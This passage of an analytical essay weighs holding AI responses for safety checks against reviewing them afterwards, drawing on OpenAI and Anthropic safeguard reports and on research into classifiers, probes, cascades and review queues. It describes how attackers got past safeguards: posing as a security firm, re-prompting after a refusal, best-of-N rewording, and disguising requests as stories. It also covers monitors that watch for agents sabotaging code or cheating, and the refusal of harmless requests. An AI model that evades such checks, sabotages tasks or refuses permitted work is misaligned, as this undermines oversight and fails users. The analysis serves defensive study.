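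Later evidence supports having some kind of separate check. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, compares versions of a newer OpenAI model that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. On one biology test, an early version with the system-level classifiers turned off rarely refused requests it should have refused, while every version with the full safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests even without the classifiers.

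A model can evidently lose a safe behavior between releases, and the safeguards around it can compensate. The test supports checking the model's output, but it didn't measure how long the safeguards took, so it doesn't show whether users need to wait for the result.

### What users are told

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a help page for ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, explains that an extra automated check may make a response take longer than usual. Users don't need to do anything while the check runs, and the response continues afterwards if OpenAI can provide it safely. The page also explains that a notice about an additional check doesn't by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

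If the response never appears, OpenAI suggests trying again with a narrower request and only the context needed to explain the goal. It advises people doing security work to focus on a defensive outcome and leave out attack details the task doesn't need. Rewording a request doesn't change whether OpenAI allows it, the company adds. Users whose clearly harmless or authorized requests keep failing can contact support with the exact message, the time, the request ID if they have one and a short description without sensitive details.

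From this, users learn a little about what is happening, but not how long it will take or what prompted it. Some vagueness is understandable, since a precise explanation would also help someone testing the system's limits. The more important weakness is that no one asks users anything during the hold, so they can explain themselves only after the block, by writing to support.

That matters most for cybersecurity, where a deeper check has the same problem as a quick one, because it's often unclear from the conversation whether the user has permission. If the deeper check's result is as uncertain as the first, the user has waited for nothing and the company still has to choose between sending the response and refusing it.

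OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with cyber safeguards that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. "Potentially harmful" can cover a lot of legitimate work, so the tenfold increase isn't evidence that the safeguards stop ten times as many malicious users. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards create friction for harmless users, and it lets people in ChatGPT and Codex easily retry a prompt on a less capable model. This resembles Anthropic's fallback to Opus, except that the user chooses to switch.

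### What changed with GPT-6

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had warned users that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. The company expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

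OpenAI warned that the system might interrupt tasks in which an agent runs for a long time, or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, as well as security professionals' work. Someone who leaves an agent to reorganize a large collection of software overnight could find in the morning that it stopped at midnight.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company kept the main design, in which activation classifiers pause the stream while a separate check runs, and a topical classifier and safety reasoner work in two tiers. But for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and the monitoring system takes in more context. The extra context seems the more promising change, because someone can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable, and a check that reads only the latest response will miss this however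 long it takes.

The card also includes results from SecureBio that show both sides of the trade-off. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also turned away more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with about 1%. The improvement can't be credited to the holds, because the test counts the model's own refusals as well as blocks by the surrounding system, and OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more reliably.

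GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22 with the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News reports in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It did release GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak.

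The developer guide, the help page and the safeguards chapters of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards give no figures for how often OpenAI holds a response, how long a hold lasts, or what share of held responses it releases. Nobody outside the company can therefore do the arithmetic at the start of this section with real numbers. A two-second hold on one response in 10,000 would be hard to object to, but a 30-second hold on one in 50, nearly all of them harmless, would need a much better defense than OpenAI has published.

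OpenAI doesn't make users wait for every check on Astra. It also introduced a monitor that checks whether the model exceeds its user's instructions, such as by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes nobody requested. This monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause or end the conversation if it detects a potentially serious problem. Users of some products can then review what happened and decide whether to resume, but API conversations can't continue once stopped.

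For some API requests, the monitor can't connect the separate steps of a task or pause the task automatically. It can only send an alert. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. A hold before each action would reduce that risk, but an agent that takes hundreds of actions would have to wait hundreds of times.

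## The case for answering at once and reviewing afterwards

The main reason to respond immediately and review the records later is that an attacker who needs hundreds of responses gives the company hundreds of chances to notice the misuse. The company sends almost every response without delay, so harmless users never wait. It stores the responses and studies each account's history as it grows. If the history shows serious misuse, the company closes the account and the attacker gets no more help.

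But the attacker keeps every response that arrived before the ban, because a response can't be reversed the way a disputed card payment can be through a chargeback. Answering first and reviewing afterwards therefore works only if the early responses in a harmful project do little damage by themselves and the review catches the misuse before the later ones go out.

### Evidence that builds up

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A system administrator could easily ask either question and might ask both, but the two together look more like a plan for a break-in.

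Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes small changes to a prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets through. The successful version may look harmless, which could be why it succeeded. The failed attempts before it are much better evidence of what the user was doing.

People can hide the purpose of a software project in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes two units linked to Iranian security agencies that used Claude to build surveillance tools. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of the requests for software. One of the tools was a browser extension that collected people's identities and was disguised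 as a prayer-times utility. Much of the code in such a tool would look ordinary in any other extension.

Holding the first request longer would have achieved little in any of these examples, because the user hadn't yet sent the requests that revealed the plan. But by the fiftieth request, the company could review the 49 earlier ones before releasing its next response, if it has kept them. The company therefore needs a record of what each user has done, which it can check either during a request or overnight.

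Reviewing afterwards takes less computation than checking before each response. A check that rereads the whole history before each of 100 responses reads 4,950 earlier exchanges as well as the 100 new ones, while a single review at the end reads only 100. Summaries reduce the work. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes condensing each interaction into a summary and then analyzing the summaries together for signs of trouble across an account. The company's investigators also compare sudden spikes in activity with an account's usual pattern, and watch forums where hackers talk.

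### Why a weak monitor can be enough

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, set out the arithmetic behind this approach in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay written when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were the leading models. If making a biological weapon takes 100 questions, and a monitor has only a 5% chance of catching each one, the chance that all 100 get past it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The company therefore has a 99.4% chance of catching the user before the last question.

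OpenAI makes a similar argument for blocking individual responses, but a ban sets users back further because they have to start over instead of just rewording the question and trying again. Redwood Research would also refer the case to the FBI.

Besides a monitor, the proposal includes a separate service for people who want answers to advanced biology questions. They would submit identification such as a passport and perhaps pay five times the normal price. Experts would read the most suspicious exchanges before the company banned anyone. This review is essential even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, because a legitimate biologist who asks 1,000 questions has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

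The 99.4% figure also depends heavily on how many questions the user needs answered. If ten good answers are enough, the same monitor catches the user only 40% of the time. Redwood Research acknowledges that a threat involving between one and 30 questions would undermine the plan, though it doubts that so little help would get a weapon built. Even at 99.4%, if 200 people tried, about one would get through on average. The essay proposes setting a limit in advance. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempted weapons, the company would shut the service down or make the monitoring much more reliable.

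For cybercrime, Redwood Research thought a company could tolerate far more misses, since thousands of professional hackers already exist and AI mainly makes their work cheaper. It suggested that a company might only need to keep criminal requests below 100,000 to keep damage below $100 million. That view now looks too relaxed, because Anthropic's 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters reaching airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

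### Thirty days of stored conversations

A company can't review conversations afterwards if it deletes them as soon as it responds. Before June 2026, approved business customers could use Anthropic's models with zero data retention. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month, it withdrew that option for both. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos under this policy.

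Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from these models for at least 30 days. Automated systems scan them for harmful content, and Anthropic then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer. The rule also applies when customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Individual subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

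By default, no employee can read this material. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do so. These limits protect customers, who still have to trust Anthropic to apply them. An attacker who spreads a project over several months could also outlast the 30-day window if no early step triggers a flag.

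Anthropic expected customers to dislike its data retention policy. It admitted that the decision could hurt its business but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", Axios reports. Many customers have their own rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. A bank that lets another company store its data may also have to notify its clients and rewrite contracts.

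By early September, Anthropic had dropped its data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from businesses that found it hard to use the models with sensitive information. Eligible customers could temporarily use Fable with zero data retention while Anthropic finished an alternative.

This concession is awkward for Anthropic, which had called retention essential. The added risk was probably modest, since the arrangement covered customers' own internal applications and Anthropic's live classifiers kept running. But Anthropic also cites stolen credentials as a reason for storing data, and a thief can do as much with a reputable bank's access key as with any other customer's.

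### Leaving the data with the customer

The alternative to delaying responses is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it designed the system with more than 100 businesses. Customers can keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated monitors check a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Any flag goes to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

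Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that Anthropic's monitoring system entered public beta in November 2026. When the monitors find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team investigates. Eligible organizations can use the system on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, while support for Microsoft's Foundry was still to come. When Amazon's Bedrock or Google hosts the model, that provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its cloud.

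The design works well when the customer is the victim, because a company wants to know if a thief has its access key, an employee is planning an attack, or an agent has broken into a database without permission. It works less well if the customer's management is behind the misuse, because the flag then goes to the people responsible. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully which customers are eligible.

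OpenAI previewed its own version in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). Its Private Safety Processing also looks for patterns across related interactions. It uses content that is either stored by the customer or stored by OpenAI and encrypted with keys only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI was then testing the system with early customers and planned to start a wider rollout in September.

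OpenAI can therefore still act against a dishonest customer, but its staff may have to do so without reading the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that a person who reviews a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Under OpenAI's system, that person has to work for the customer, which can share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

Both arrangements are for businesses, and people with personal subscriptions to ChatGPT or Claude get neither. Later review therefore reduces privacy mostly for the customers with the least bargaining power.

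Under its ordinary zero data retention agreements, Anthropic discards conversations but keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It can therefore see, for example, that an account has triggered 40 cyber flags in a week, even though it can no longer read what the user asked.

### Suspending an account

OpenAI's developer guide *Cybersecurity checks* describes how the company acts on a pattern of requests. Automated systems monitor traffic to API models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access while it reviews the activity, and further requests return an error.

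The suspension can cover one person or a whole organization. If developers attach a separate safety identifier to each of their users, OpenAI can suspend only the user it suspects of misuse, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, one person's misuse may cause everyone who uses the developer's product to lose access.

Reviewing afterwards spares almost all users a delay, but the few who are wrongly suspended lose much more time. OpenAI cuts off some customers for seven days and invites them to contact support if they need access back sooner. A seven-day suspension is milder than OpenAI's permanent block on an identifier, but it's a long time for a security tester in the middle of a job. Someone who loses a 40-hour working week loses as much time as 48,000 users who each wait three seconds.

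Suspending an account during review is also a hold, but on the account instead of a response. Redwood Research proposes something similar, pausing users who have many requests waiting for a human auditor, because a backlog would otherwise give attackers extra time.

Customers with zero data retention face the same account-level process, but OpenAI also blocks individual requests that look suspicious, sometimes partway through a streamed response. OpenAI has more reason to stop a doubtful exchange immediately if it can't review it later. These customers gain privacy but probably have more legitimate requests blocked.

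Storing conversations for later review is an imperfect substitute for inline checks. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 but also gave the model unusually cautious inline checks. Retention evidently didn't make the company comfortable with letting more conversations through.

### What happened before the bans

Later review does find attackers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, about 16 a week, and included only cases with enough detail to analyze. It is harder to tell how much damage the attackers did before they were banned.

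Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude to help by posing as a security firm testing defenses. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organizations, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) adds that a few of the break-ins succeeded.

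The table sets this campaign beside two from the 2026 report.

| Operation | Known timing | Harm before it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage group, 2025 | Detection in mid-September, then bans over about ten days | Break-ins at a small number of about 30 targets |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | One stolen AI access key in use for about three weeks | A break-in at a French retail chain and attacks on other organizations |
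| French-speaking hacktivist, spring 2026 | A month of activity, all on stolen keys | Theft of about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

The ten days count from detection, not from the group's first request. The other two figures measure how long the attackers kept using stolen keys, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly Anthropic noticed. Weeks are still a long time in this kind of crime. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took about three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of one victim's cloud systems.

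If the company reviewed its records once a night, it would see a typical request about 12 hours after responding to it. That is too late to stop a three-hour intrusion, though the review could still protect the next victim. A weapons project that needs hundreds or thousands of questions would leave much more time to intervene. Later review is therefore better suited to slow projects than to fast attacks, unless the company runs it almost continuously.

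Stolen keys make detection harder because the activity appears to belong to an honest customer. The hacktivist built a tool that switched between keys and blended its requests with the owners' normal traffic. A reviewer's best clue may be a change in behavior, such as a shop's customer service bot starting to scan networks. To see that change, the reviewer needs a record of what the account normally does.

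The 2026 report also gives a good reason not to rely on inline checks alone. In one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. In another, it helped across many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic found the activity later and only then banned the accounts.

The reports don't show what share of misuse later review catches, because they include only the operations that Anthropic found. The company also chose the most notable cases, not typical ones. It found only one case involving Fable or Mythos, which was distillation. Attackers may have avoided those models because of their safeguards, but the models were also on sale for less than three months of the period, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

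### Scientists whose purpose was unclear

The same report covers biological research. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity, found about 35 separate research efforts that might be cause for concern, and described five in detail. The company banned the accounts involved, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

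The people in the five cases were working scientists. One wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, meaning research that gives the virus new abilities. Another was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The users had got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, but Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't be certain whether they intended harm or were doing legitimate science.

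Anthropic could evidently tell from a month of records what these researchers were working on, but not why. Reviewing more history therefore doesn't necessarily reveal intent, which also limits a deeper check on a single response. The researchers had received some help before the bans, and any who intended harm still have it. If none did, Anthropic cut off scientists for work that many laboratories do openly. The decision was probably easier because the researchers had evaded the regional blocks, which breaks Anthropic's rules whatever the purpose.

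### After a ban

A ban can also come too late. One customer, probably a consultant in Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but had no effect on the finished system, which runs on local models. Redwood Research likewise accepts that its plan doesn't address open-weight models, which people can run without any company monitoring their use.

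Other banned users come back. Anthropic tracks the digital signatures of some attackers to recognize them, but criminals sell access through resellers who replace each stolen key when it stops working. One group that Anthropic investigated had automated account creation on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, including the identity checks.

The 99.4% figure is much weaker evidence if attackers can replace banned accounts. A monitor that catches 5% of harmful questions will produce about five bans per 100 questions. An attacker with only one account will almost certainly be banned before finishing all 100. An attacker who can replace each banned account will need about six accounts and will receive all 100 responses, because the review happens after delivery. The value of a ban therefore depends largely on how much a new account costs.

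## Whether more review time catches more misuse

The case for each kind of check depends partly on how much more misuse a company would catch if it took longer to decide. Waiting helps only if the company uses the time, for example to run more computation on the same text, see more of the response, learn more about the user, or have a person read the exchange. Researchers have tested extra computation far more than the other options, and the results are less favorable to long checks than one might expect.

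### Letting the check reason

Na (2026, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*) tested whether a safety reasoner's written reasoning improves its verdicts by training two copies of a small Llama model on the same 127,465 examples. One copy learned to write its reasoning before its verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. On public tests, the copy that wrote its reasoning scored 81.35 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision, and the verdict-only copy scored 81.42.

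Na also found that rerunning the reasoning changed a reasoning model's verdict on only about 5% of inputs. The chance of harm estimated from the model's internal signals was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end, so the written reasoning seems mostly to justify a verdict the model has already reached.

Reasoning also has a theoretical limit. A model generates its reasoning from the text it is given, so the reasoning can't contain information about harm that the text lacks. It can only make the text's information easier to use, as working on paper does for long division. There may be little to work out if the question is simply whether a message asks for malware.

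Reasoning can make a check worse at the low false-alarm rates a company would use. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, that reasoning tended to help models classify more texts correctly. But when they let a trained safety classifier flag at most 1% of harmless texts, it caught 40.0% of the harmful ones without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

A company lowers its false positive rate by requiring a higher score before it flags anything, which works only if mistaken flags tend to score lower than correct ones. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1. In one example, a model first gave a harmless input a 9% chance of being unsafe, but a 99% chance by the end of its reasoning. When mistaken and correct flags have similar scores, raising the threshold removes correct flags along with the mistaken ones.

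The earlier arithmetic on holds was based on a hypothetical deeper check that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. Chegini and colleagues' reasoning classifier caught only 46% at that false positive rate, so a company can't assume that a slower check is accurate. The classifier was a small model tested on a broad mix of public datasets, and a company's own reasoning model may do much better.

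Chegini and colleagues found that averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning is a partial remedy. They tested this on a related task, spotting when an answer to a question about COVID-19 isn't supported by its sources. At a 1% false positive rate, the model caught 26.6% of unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% with the average. A company that runs a slow check should therefore probably also keep the quick check's score, as Anthropic does when it combines the scores of its probe and its classifier.

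The best evidence for spending more computation on review comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues. They had models look for misbehavior by AI agents, such as sabotaging code or cheating on an impossible task. When a weak model monitored a stronger agent, giving the monitor more computation improved detection. The improvement was steeper when the monitor could also read the agent's reasoning.

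These findings can be reconciled. An agent's record can be long and the evidence in it hard to find, whereas Na's tests were mostly short or had the decisive words near the beginning. Na expects reasoning to help when a decision takes several steps, combines several rules or requires looking something up. Applying a detailed policy on biology research fits that description much better than checking for rude messages does. OpenAI evidently considers the computation worthwhile. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computation in some of its recent launches.

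Even where reasoning helps, it requires only a short wait, which may get shorter. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that one reasoning check took about 10 seconds per verdict, while a check that gave only a label took 68 milliseconds and judged responses more accurately. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a check that reasons through internal calculations instead of written words. It took 57 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 792 for a written-reasoning model of the same size, and had a higher F1 score on requests (82.8 compared with 81.0).

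### Asking a more capable model

A company can also spend the time on a larger model. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety organization CeSIA. The benchmark compares specialized filters, such as LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard, with general models instructed to classify a prompt as harmful or benign.

CeSIA tested the systems on 990 plainly worded prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreaks. Half of each system's score came from leaving plain harmless prompts alone, a quarter from catching plain harmful prompts, and a quarter from catching disguised ones. The general models did much better than the filters. In some of the most dangerous categories, including hacking and weapons of mass destruction, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plain requests. Some filters had learned to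 recognize the wording of jailbreaks instead of the harm, so they flagged jailbreak templates even when the request inside was for a hot chocolate recipe.

CeSIA ran these tests in early 2025 without access to the classifiers that the major AI companies use. Some of the filters it tested were also designed to detect jailbreaks rather than harmful subjects. The result supports a capable check much more than a long wait, because a general model can give a one-word verdict quickly. CeSIA also had three models vote, which raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%. That test had only 100 prompts, so the gain was only a few cases, and a company could run the three models at the same time so the user wouldn't have to wait for each in turn.

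A Google DeepMind study comes closer to a real service. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared activation probes with Gemini models prompted to judge the same text. Every check used only the user's input, before any response.

The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on material that differed from the training data. The tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, conversations that turned malicious gradually, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. They also included harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

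To compare the checks, the team combined their error rates into one weighted figure. The weights were 50 for wrongly flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for wrongly flagging a security question that resembles an attack. Because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, a single missed attack still counts for much more than a single false flag on ordinary traffic. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, it counts for about 10,000 times as much.

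| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Gradual attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

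The more expensive Pro model missed more attacks of every kind than Flash did, so paying for a bigger model doesn't guarantee a better check. Flash did better than the probe on gradual attacks and stories, while the probe did better on known jailbreaks and harmless security questions.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade passes requests whose probe score is below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. Flash classifies only the cases in between. When about 8% of cases went to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also achieve a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

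Results got worse when Flash reviewed more than the optimal share of cases. When the probe is confident, it is apparently right often enough that Flash's review introduces more mistakes than it corrects. If that holds elsewhere, a company that gave every request a long second review would make slower and less accurate decisions.

However, the error bars are wide and most overlap, so the cascade's lead over Flash may be partly due to chance. Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing approach until one works. Flash missed a fifth of the attacks disguised as stories, and giving it more time to read the same stories might not help.

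Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, measured how many attacks a cascade can miss at its first stage, where simple word-based classifiers send uncertain cases to a neural network. They trained the cascade on four collections of attacks and tested it on five others. The simple classifiers confidently labelled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks harmless, so those attacks never reached the neural network, and a longer check there couldn't have caught them. To discover such attacks, a company has to examine some of the traffic that looked safe, which it can do afterwards without delaying anyone.

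### Waiting for more of the response

It clearly helps a monitor to see the response, but most of the benefit seems to come from the early part of the text. After reading 30% of the text, Mishra and colleagues' classifiers came within 5% to 15% of the scores they reached on the full text. The remaining question is how much evidence a monitor should collect before it raises an alarm.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two monitors that use the same scores from one checking model. The simple monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. The other is a sequential test that learns what the scores of safe and unsafe text look like at each step and accumulates evidence as the text goes on.

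The team set the simple monitor's threshold by running it on examples known to be safe and choosing the most sensitive setting that kept false alarms within a limit. One of their methods adds a small correction for sample size. With 1,000 safe examples and a limit of 1%, the monitor may flag at most nine. A limit of 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's finished system flagged, would require at least 1,999 safe examples, and with exactly that many the monitor could flag none. The resulting guarantee on false alarms holds on average if future traffic resembles the sample, but it doesn't limit how many attacks get through.

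On mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant a wrong answer, the sequential tests caught more mistakes than the simple monitor, but much later. The simple monitor raised its alarms about halfway through the solution. On harmful conversations, a sequential test caught the most in a set of attacks that Anthropic had collected, while the simple monitor caught the most in the dataset that Li and colleagues built. The simple monitor raised its alarms earlier on both datasets.

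The quality of the scores mattered more than how the monitor accumulated evidence. On Li and colleagues' data, with a checking model trained for the task, the simple monitor caught nearly everything. On the Anthropic conversations, which relied on Llama Guard's scores, no monitor reached 80% detection. In another mathematics test, the team replaced the trained checker with the writing model's own word probabilities, which needed almost no extra computation. At a false alarm rate of around 30%, detection fell from over 90% to about 50%.

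Schirmer and colleagues treat early detection as an advantage because it limits what the user sees when a response is already streaming. If the company holds the whole response until the review ends, the user sees nothing before a late alarm, so the company can use the test that waits for more text. But the false alarm limits in the word-probability test ranged from 5% to 50%. Even 5% would mean 500,000 false alarms a day in a service with 10 million harmless responses a day, so these monitors would need much stricter settings before they could run on all traffic.

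### Learning more about the user

These studies tested checks on a prompt, a conversation or an agent's record. None of the checks used a real customer's account history, so the evidence on user context is indirect.

Some encouraging evidence suggests that monitors detect more when they have more information. Guan and colleagues' monitors were only moderately good when given just an agent's actions. They did much better with the agent's reasoning alone, and generally best when they had everything. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's answers also improved detection in many of the tests. The added information made extra computation more useful too.

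But more context can also make misuse harder to spot. In the Gemini study, Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 13.5% of those that developed over a conversation, even though its input included the whole conversation. The problem would be worse for a check that reads months of an account's history.

The company already has most of this context, so it can also use it without delaying the response. It needs more time only if it has to ask the user for something new. An honest user can answer, perhaps with a document showing permission to test a network, but an attacker can lie, so the answer helps mainly if the company can verify it.

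### What people can review

The usual reason for proposing to hold responses for hours is to allow human review, but the volume of requests quickly makes this difficult. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A quick first check flags 1% of the harmless requests and 95% of the harmful ones. A slower second check examines only the flagged requests, and keeps the flag on 2% of the harmless ones and 90% of the harmful ones.

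| Point in the process | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 9,999,900 | 100 | 0.001% |
| After the first check | 99,999 | 95 | 0.09% |
| After the second check | 2,000 | 85.5 | 4.1% |

People would have about 2,085 requests to review each day. At five minutes each, that is about 174 hours of reading. If a reviewer can read for six hours per shift, the company would need 29 reviewers on duty every day of the year, all able to tell dangerous biology or hacking requests from ordinary ones. They would read about 23 harmless requests for every harmful one.

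These assumptions are generous because the two checks together flag about 0.02% of traffic, less than half the rate for Anthropic's finished system. At Anthropic's rate, the reviewers would have to read 5,000 requests a day, which would take about 417 hours. Nearly all the work comes from harmless requests, so if only 10 requests a day were harmful instead of 100, the reviewers would still have about 2,009 to read.

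The average number of responses on hold equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one waits, a basic result in the study of queues called Little's law. At 2,085 requests a day, or about 87 an hour, an average wait of four hours means an average of about 350 responses on hold. The law applies whatever order the reviewers work in, as long as they keep up. If they could read for only 170 hours a day in total, the queue would grow by about 45 requests a day and waits would keep getting longer.

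A four-hour hold also includes only five minutes of review. The request spends the other three hours and 55 minutes in a queue, and nobody learns anything about it in that time. The wait depends on how busy the reviewers are. In the simplest textbook model, each reviewer has a separate queue and requests arrive at random. The average time from arrival to decision is then the review time divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. For a five-minute review, that average is 25 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and over four hours at 98%. Hiring about a fifth more reviewers would bring 98% down to about 80%, which would cut most of the delay without changing the quality of each review.

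Social media companies have for years had far more posts than their reviewers can read. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Automated systems have to decide almost every case, and the difficult choice is which few posts to send to human reviewers.

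Platforms often use fixed thresholds to decide which posts people review, sending them whatever falls between "clearly fine" and "clearly harmful". Lykouris and Weng show that this can waste reviewers' time, because the numbers of posts and available reviewers change. Their method sends a post to a person only if the expected harm from relying on the automated verdict outweighs the delay it would add for other posts, so the expected harm must be greater when the queue is long. This is sensible for ordinary posts, but an AI company would have to use it carefully, because an attacker could flood the queue with doubtful requests to make the company less selective about what it releases.

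Mistakes by the automated checks also delay human review. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) model a service in which a classifier decides which posts a reviewer should see first. When it wrongly gives a post priority, the posts behind it wait longer. The paper recommends choosing a classifier by the total harm from the delays it causes, because the one with the best precision or recall may not minimize that harm.

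Human review can also improve the quick automated checks. *QUEST* (2021), which describes Facebook's tool for simulating its review queues, says the company divides reviewers' time between enforcing its rules and labelling examples to train its classifiers. But an AI company can get the same labels by having people read exchanges after users have received the responses, so this benefit isn't a reason to hold them.

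The reviewers in these models are also more reliable than real ones. Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer sees a post's true harm. Anthropic's staff had a month of records and still couldn't be sure whether the scientists they banned meant any harm, and a reviewer with five minutes and one conversation will often know less.

### Where added time stops helping

In the 10-million-request example, the automated checks miss 14.5 of the 100 harmful requests. Those never reach human reviewers, so more review time can't catch them. Reviewers can only sort the 2,085 requests they receive, which raises precision but leaves recall at 85.5% at best.

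If the company dropped the second check and had reviewers read everything the first check flagged, they could catch up to 9.5 more harmful requests a day. Reading time would rise from 174 to about 8,340 hours a day, or roughly 860 extra hours for each additional harmful request. Improving the second check's recall from 90% to 95% would catch half of those additional requests with almost no extra reading.

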